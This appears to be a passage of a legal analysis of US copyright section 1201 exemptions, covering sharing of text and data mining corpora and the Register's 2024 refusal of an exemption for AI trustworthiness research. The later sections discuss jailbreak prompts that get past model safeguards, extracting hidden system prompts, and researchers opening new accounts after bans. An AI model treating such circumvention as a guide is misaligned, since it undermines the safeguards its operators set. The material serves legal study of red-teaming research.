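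University A can now give a researcher at University B a login even if B owns none of the films. She can watch scenes to label the ones that show smoking, and run her own analysis if A's system supports it. She can't download the films, and A can't send B a hard drive of them, even if B has bought the same 1,000 discs. She can presumably take her table of results back to B, because it isn't a copy of any film. A can refuse her access, because the exemption permits sharing but doesn't require it.

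| Condition | 2021 rule | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Security standard | Measures agreed with copyright owners or, failing that, those for the institution's own highly confidential information | Measures agreed with all interested owners, or those for the institution's own highly confidential information |
| Who may ask about security | Owners of works in the corpus | Owners who reasonably believe their work is in the corpus, and their trade associations |
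| When the institution must answer | Only if it uses its own standard | Under either standard |
| Viewing | By the person who broke the lock, to verify findings | By anyone doing the research or teaching, solely for that purpose |
| Use by outside researchers | Collaboration or replication | Any text and data mining research or teaching, through a secure login |
| Sending copies to other institutions | Not allowed | Not allowed |

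### What gets in the way in practice

Authors Alliance held its interviews between September and November 2023, so they describe experiences under the 2021 rules. It was also campaigning for broader exemptions, and several interviewees had written in support. Its report is therefore better evidence of what the problems are than of how common they are.

Some of the problems affect outside researchers' access to corpora, which the 2024 change depends on. One librarian told Howard-Sukhil that it was "all but impossible" to get a university login for an outsider. When researchers at different universities worked together, they almost always stored their corpus on a service like Google Drive or Dropbox. This fits poorly with the exemptions, which require the university to prevent downloading. Universities that keep corpora in high-security systems may not let outsiders in at all.

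Hosting is also expensive. One film scholar faced a bill of about $500 a month for 12 terabytes of storage, or $6,000 a year, nearly as much as Cooper's project spent on buying and unlocking its DVDs. Another scholar copied DVDs at lower quality because the university limited file sizes. Hosts get nothing under the exemption for bearing these costs for other people's research.

For e-books, licences are often a bigger obstacle than security. The terms for Amazon's Kindle, Apple's e-books and Barnes & Noble's Nook forbid customers to break the locks, and Authors Alliance estimates that Kindle has about 81% of the consumer e-book market. Many scholars who work on texts had never used the exemption, and one called it little more than "symbolic". Log-in access helps a little, because an outside researcher can use a corpus without buying the e-books, but the host must still obtain them.

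Some interviewees also thought the rules were stricter than they are. Several believed they had to destroy their data at the end of a project, and others believed the exemptions did not cover teaching. One librarian estimated that 90% of the scholars who came with an idea for a text and data mining project gave it up because of the work involved and the uncertainty about copyright.

HathiTrust's research centre already offered one alternative, a version of log-in access in which staff checked results before releasing them. Some scholars said it was their only way to get the books they needed. In October 2024, after the interviews, HathiTrust published plans to end the centre's services in 2026, which makes corpora at individual universities more important.

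There is still little evidence about whether universities are giving outsiders access to their corpora. The August 2026 petition to renew the e-book exemption contains no example of a shared corpus.

### Proposals in the 2027 cycle

Renewal would leave all three conditions unchanged, so a change could come only from one of the ten classes of proposals the U.S. Copyright Office is now considering. ARL (2026), a newsletter from the Association of Research Libraries, mentions only a petition to renew the text and data mining exemption. This suggests that the library associations and Authors Alliance are not asking for distribution this time, though someone else could be.

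In 2024 the Register invited both sides to bring more ideas about security to this cycle, and Howard-Sukhil thought a proposal with proper logistical details might win permission to send copies. If nobody has made such a proposal, universities will have to rely on logins until at least October 2030.

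## The proposed exemption for AI trustworthiness research

In the same 2024 cycle, the Register refused an exemption that would have let people test AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour. She considered the research valuable and probably lawful, but she did not think section 1201 was preventing it.

### How a petition about bias grew

Jonathan Weiss of Chinnu, an IT security and consulting company, petitioned in 2023 for permission to bypass the access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". LexBlog quotes his argument that making AI decisions fair is "a societal imperative". Weiss proposed no regulatory wording, filed no opening comment and did not speak at the hearing, but he endorsed the broader versions of the exemption that his supporters wrote.

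HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, argued in its *Short Comment to US Copyright Office* (2023) that the law should also protect independent tests for discrimination and other harmful outputs. The Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group for security researchers, drafted an exemption for good-faith "AI alignment research" on any device that runs an AI system. OpenPolicy, whose chief executive Amit Elazari had audited algorithms at Berkeley, wanted the exemption to cover more than generative AI. In the reply round, a group of academics suggested replacing "alignment" with "trustworthiness", which they considered a more common and broader term, and the Council agreed. By then the proposal covered research into bias, discrimination, infringement and harmful outputs of any kind.

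The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Office about the value of such research. Warner wanted the Office to expand the existing security research exemption instead of creating a new one, FedScoop reported.

Cohen's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* recounts that security researchers won their exemption in 2015. It lets people break access controls on software to look for security flaws in good faith, if they lawfully acquired the device or have permission from the system's owner or operator. Supporters of the proposed AI exemption feared that the 2015 exemption would not cover many of the problems AI testers look for. For example, a chatbot that gives worse housing advice to Black users may have no security flaw.

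Opponents said the proposal had no real limits. The organizations that license DVD and Blu-ray encryption worried that it would cover disc players with built-in AI, and Joint Creators II, a coalition of copyright owners, said it could reach "any computer under the sun". ACT | The App Association, a trade group for app developers, wanted legislators and regulators to settle such questions. The most important objection was that supporters had not identified any access control that researchers needed to break. Joint Creators II and the disc licensors said that the real obstacle was the companies' terms of use, and that the Copyright Office cannot release anyone from a contract.

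### The class the Register considered

The Register first narrowed the proposal to what the evidence covered, which was trustworthiness research on online generative AI services such as ChatGPT or Midjourney. The U.S. Copyright Office explains each cut in the Register's recommendation. She kept the broad purpose because researchers seemed to use similar methods whatever harm they were studying. For example, one team had tested 13 kinds of forbidden content, from fraud to health advice.

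She excluded other kinds of AI because nobody gave an example of section 1201 hindering research on them. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, told the hearing that the distinction between generative and other AI was "a little bit artificial". He was probably right about the research, but he gave no example of section 1201 hindering work on other kinds of AI either.

She also excluded AI that runs on people's own devices. The supporters had cited research on models that anyone can download, but no case in which researchers had trouble doing that research. The academics' main study in fact said that independent testers concentrate on Meta's open models because they can run those models without risking their accounts.

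The supporters' draft was also flawed because, for computer systems that researchers did not own, it covered only research that the owner or operator had authorized. Researchers with such permission do not need an exemption, and the people the supporters wanted to help did not have it. The Register therefore considered research done without authorization.

She was not sure that this research would copy anything protected. The programs that display a chat window, screen prompts or count a user's requests are probably copyrighted. But the copyright status of AI models was unsettled, and a person who uses one online may never reach the model itself. If a company could establish an infringement claim, she thought all four fair use factors would favour the researchers. They would publish information about the software, need little or none of its code, and would not replace it in the market. Her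 assessment of text and data mining was less favourable.

### Whether section 1201 is the obstacle

An exemption removes liability only under section 1201, so the supporters had to show that researchers could do the work without the ban. The Register concluded that researchers still could not, because the companies control the services. A company can close an account, refuse to sell more usage, change a model in the middle of a study or stop providing data that researchers rely on. The academics themselves wrote that the "risk of losing account access by itself may dissuade researchers".

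This is convincing but incomplete, because a researcher can face two obstacles at once. Someone willing to lose an account may still be deterred by the risk of a federal lawsuit. NTIA argued that the user agreements did not defeat the case for an exemption, because breaking one may carry a lower penalty than violating section 1201. The Register's refusal therefore depended heavily on her second finding, that section 1201 probably did not apply to the research. She considered three kinds of measure.

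**Accounts.** A login is an access control, and the Register said that hacking one could violate section 1201. But the supporters described researchers who log in with valid credentials, sometimes on a new account after the company has banned the old one. Most district courts to consider the question have held that using valid credentials without permission is not circumvention. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), for example, a company got into a competitor's service with a password that the competitor had issued to someone else. The court dismissed the section 1201 claim because the company had not bypassed the password system. The Register said that such conduct fell outside section 1201's ban on circumvention, but added that she was not approving of it.

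**Rate limits** cap how many requests a user can make in a given time. Unlike an access control, which requires the user to supply something to get in, a rate limit only requires the user to send requests more slowly. Researchers who space out their requests comply with the limit, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to do this. The Register was more tentative about other practices because the record contained little about them. She relied on a 2016 decision by a federal court in Indiana rejecting a claim over a system that blocked all traffic from certain internet providers. The system did not effectively control access because people could still reach the service from elsewhere.

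**Model safeguards** include filters on prompts and answers, hidden instructions the company adds to a conversation, and training that makes a model less likely to produce harmful content. The Register found that none of them requires a user to supply anything like a password. A "jailbreak prompt", written to get an answer the model would normally refuse, seemed to her to go through the same process as any other prompt. If the company decides that the prompt breaks its rules, the consequences come from its terms of service.

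Her weakest reason was that a "near infinite variety" of prompts gets past the safeguards, and that filters sometimes fail when nobody is attacking them. DVD encryption is also easy to defeat, but it still counts as an access control, so an unreliable filter could count too.

Her better reason is that no password or authorized process unlocks an answer that the model refuses to give, whereas a licensed player can unlock a DVD with the owner's authority. It is also hard to say what copyrighted work the safeguard protects, because the user is already using the software and the refused answer does not exist until the model generates it. The disc licensors similarly argued that getting around a safeguard on outputs gives no more access to the underlying work.

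### Where NTIA disagreed

NTIA agreed with the Register about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about using jailbreak prompts to extract a model's system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company writes to guide the model. NTIA considered this circumvention if the company had trained the model not to reveal the instructions.

This example is stronger than an ordinary refused answer because the system prompt already exists and may be a copyrighted text. The problem of the missing key remains, since in ordinary use nobody can unlock the instructions with the company's permission. The Register said only that jailbreak prompting, as the record described it, was unlikely to fall under section 1201, and a court deciding the question would need a fuller answer.

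Because NTIA thought section 1201 covered at least this activity, it recommended an exemption modelled on the one for security research. It wanted to drop the condition that researchers lawfully acquire the device or have the operator's permission, since most of the research in the record was unauthorized. This would have fixed the flaw in the supporters' draft, but the Register had "significant reservations" about it. Earlier exemptions were for people who had lawful access to a work or device, whereas this one would mostly cover tests on other people's servers. She said she would have to consider the risk of abuse and the cost to companies of running the models, which might affect whether they could offer free or cheap services.

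### The evidence of deterrence

The supporters' evidence came mostly from published research. In one study, a team left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated tests. The team later ran a smaller experiment on Ernie and tested OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Google's chatbots without reporting any trouble. The Register accepted that account suspensions and rate limits had hindered the team's research. But the researchers did not say they would have gone further if section 1201 had allowed it.

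The supporters also cited an article by Gary Marcus and Reid Southen on whether image generators reproduce copyrighted pictures. Midjourney banned Southen twice and added a warning about "legal action" to its terms. Southen opened two more accounts and finished the project. The Register found no sign that Midjourney had threatened a claim under section 1201.

Two other pieces of evidence came from outside AI research projects. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre and colleagues, said that section 1201 discouraged research, pointed out that security researchers had once needed an exemption, and cited Weiss's petition. The Register replied that the security researchers had done different work and built a different record, and that a petition for an exemption cannot itself prove that people need one.

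After the hearing, the Hacking Policy Council (2024) and the academics wrote to the Office that the technical measures were "not theoretical" and that researchers encountered them in practice. The Register accepted that researchers encountered the measures, but this did not answer her main doubt, which was whether the measures were access controls and whether fear of section 1201 had stopped anyone.

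NTIA gave more weight to academics' statements that the law had a chilling effect, even apart from the risk of losing an account. It had some reason to do so, because researchers rarely publish papers about projects they decided not to start. The Register did not require proof of lawsuits or threatening letters either, but she wanted at least one concrete example because she doubted that a section 1201 claim could succeed. The text and data mining petitioners had given such examples in 2021, and the AI researchers could presumably have done the same if section 1201 had stopped many of them.

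### Why not grant the exemption anyway?

The Register thought an unnecessary exemption could backfire, even if the research was valuable and probably lawful, because it would imply that similar work outside its terms violates section 1201. If the exemption had covered only good-faith research on generative AI, a company could have told a journalist, or someone testing a hiring algorithm, that they needed an exemption and did not have one.

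This concern is reasonable, but the Librarian could have partly addressed it by granting the exemption with a statement that it implied nothing about other conduct. Companies might still have made the argument, but courts would have had a clear reason to reject it. The lack of evidence is a better justification for refusing the exemption.

If the Register would not recommend a new exemption, NTIA wanted her to read the security research exemption as covering at least some trustworthiness research. It suggested that a system's biased or infringing outputs might count as a "security flaw or vulnerability". HackerOne had also asked for clarification of the overlap between security and trustworthiness research.

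The Register declined for three reasons. First, nobody had petitioned to expand the security research exemption, as the rulemaking process requires. Second, AI trustworthiness research differed from security research, and the record might not have supported an expansion. Third, the exemption's requirement of lawful acquisition or permission would still have excluded most of the people who wanted help. The last reason is the strongest, because even a generous reading of "security flaw" would not have given them permission to test someone else's service.

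### What researchers gained and what they still risk

Harley Geiger, who coordinates the Hacking Policy Council, and Tanvi Chopra call the outcome good news in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. If a company threatens a researcher with a section 1201 claim over these common methods, the researcher can now point to the Register's analysis. Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, goes further, writing that the decision "clearly states" that the methods do not violate section 1201. That is a little too strong, because the Register mostly wrote that violations were unlikely on the record before her.

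The Register's opinion does not bind courts, and the decisions she cited on valid credentials and blocked traffic came from trial courts, whose rulings do not bind other courts. An exemption would have been a defence in any federal court, but only until October 2027 unless the Librarian renewed it. Her interpretation has no expiry date and is not limited to people who meet an exemption's conditions.

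Geiger and Chopra warn that section 1201 probably still prohibits researchers from breaking encryption to test an AI system for something other than security. The Register's conclusion about accounts covers people with valid credentials, but not people who defeat the login system.

Researchers also still face three risks that an exemption could not have removed:

- A company can suspend their accounts, which may end a study even if nobody sues.
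- It can sue them for breaking its terms of service.
- Unauthorized access to a computer system can violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Justice Department has a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under this law, but Geiger and Chopra say that protection for other AI testing is less clear.

Suzy Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, told reporters that the refusal was not a judgement on the research itself, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*. She suggested that Congress or other agencies might want to act.

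Longpre and colleagues had proposed a different solution, in which AI companies would voluntarily make two commitments. The first is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows agreed rules. The second is a technical safe harbour, which protects researchers from losing their accounts for doing such research. No exemption could have provided this second protection, which addresses the problem the Register considered decisive. The weakness of voluntary commitments is that the companies being tested decide whether to make them and on what terms.

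Geiger and Chopra also urged researchers to work with the Justice Department, which had said it was exploring protection under the computer fraud law for people who disclose flaws in AI systems.

### The 2027 cycle

The Register invited supporters to return in the 2027 cycle if they could show that section 1201 was hindering AI research. Gayed counts 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions. His partial list of the resulting classes includes captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair, but not AI research. The security research exemption is due for renewal, but only in its current form, so its coverage of AI testing would remain uncertain.

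A future petition would probably be stronger if it covered AI software that runs on a product the researcher owns. Suppose a carmaker encrypts a voice assistant, and a researcher buys the car to test whether the assistant understands some accents worse than others. The encryption is clearly an access control, the researcher lawfully owns the car, and the carmaker cannot end the study by closing an account. The supporters in 2024 offered no such example.
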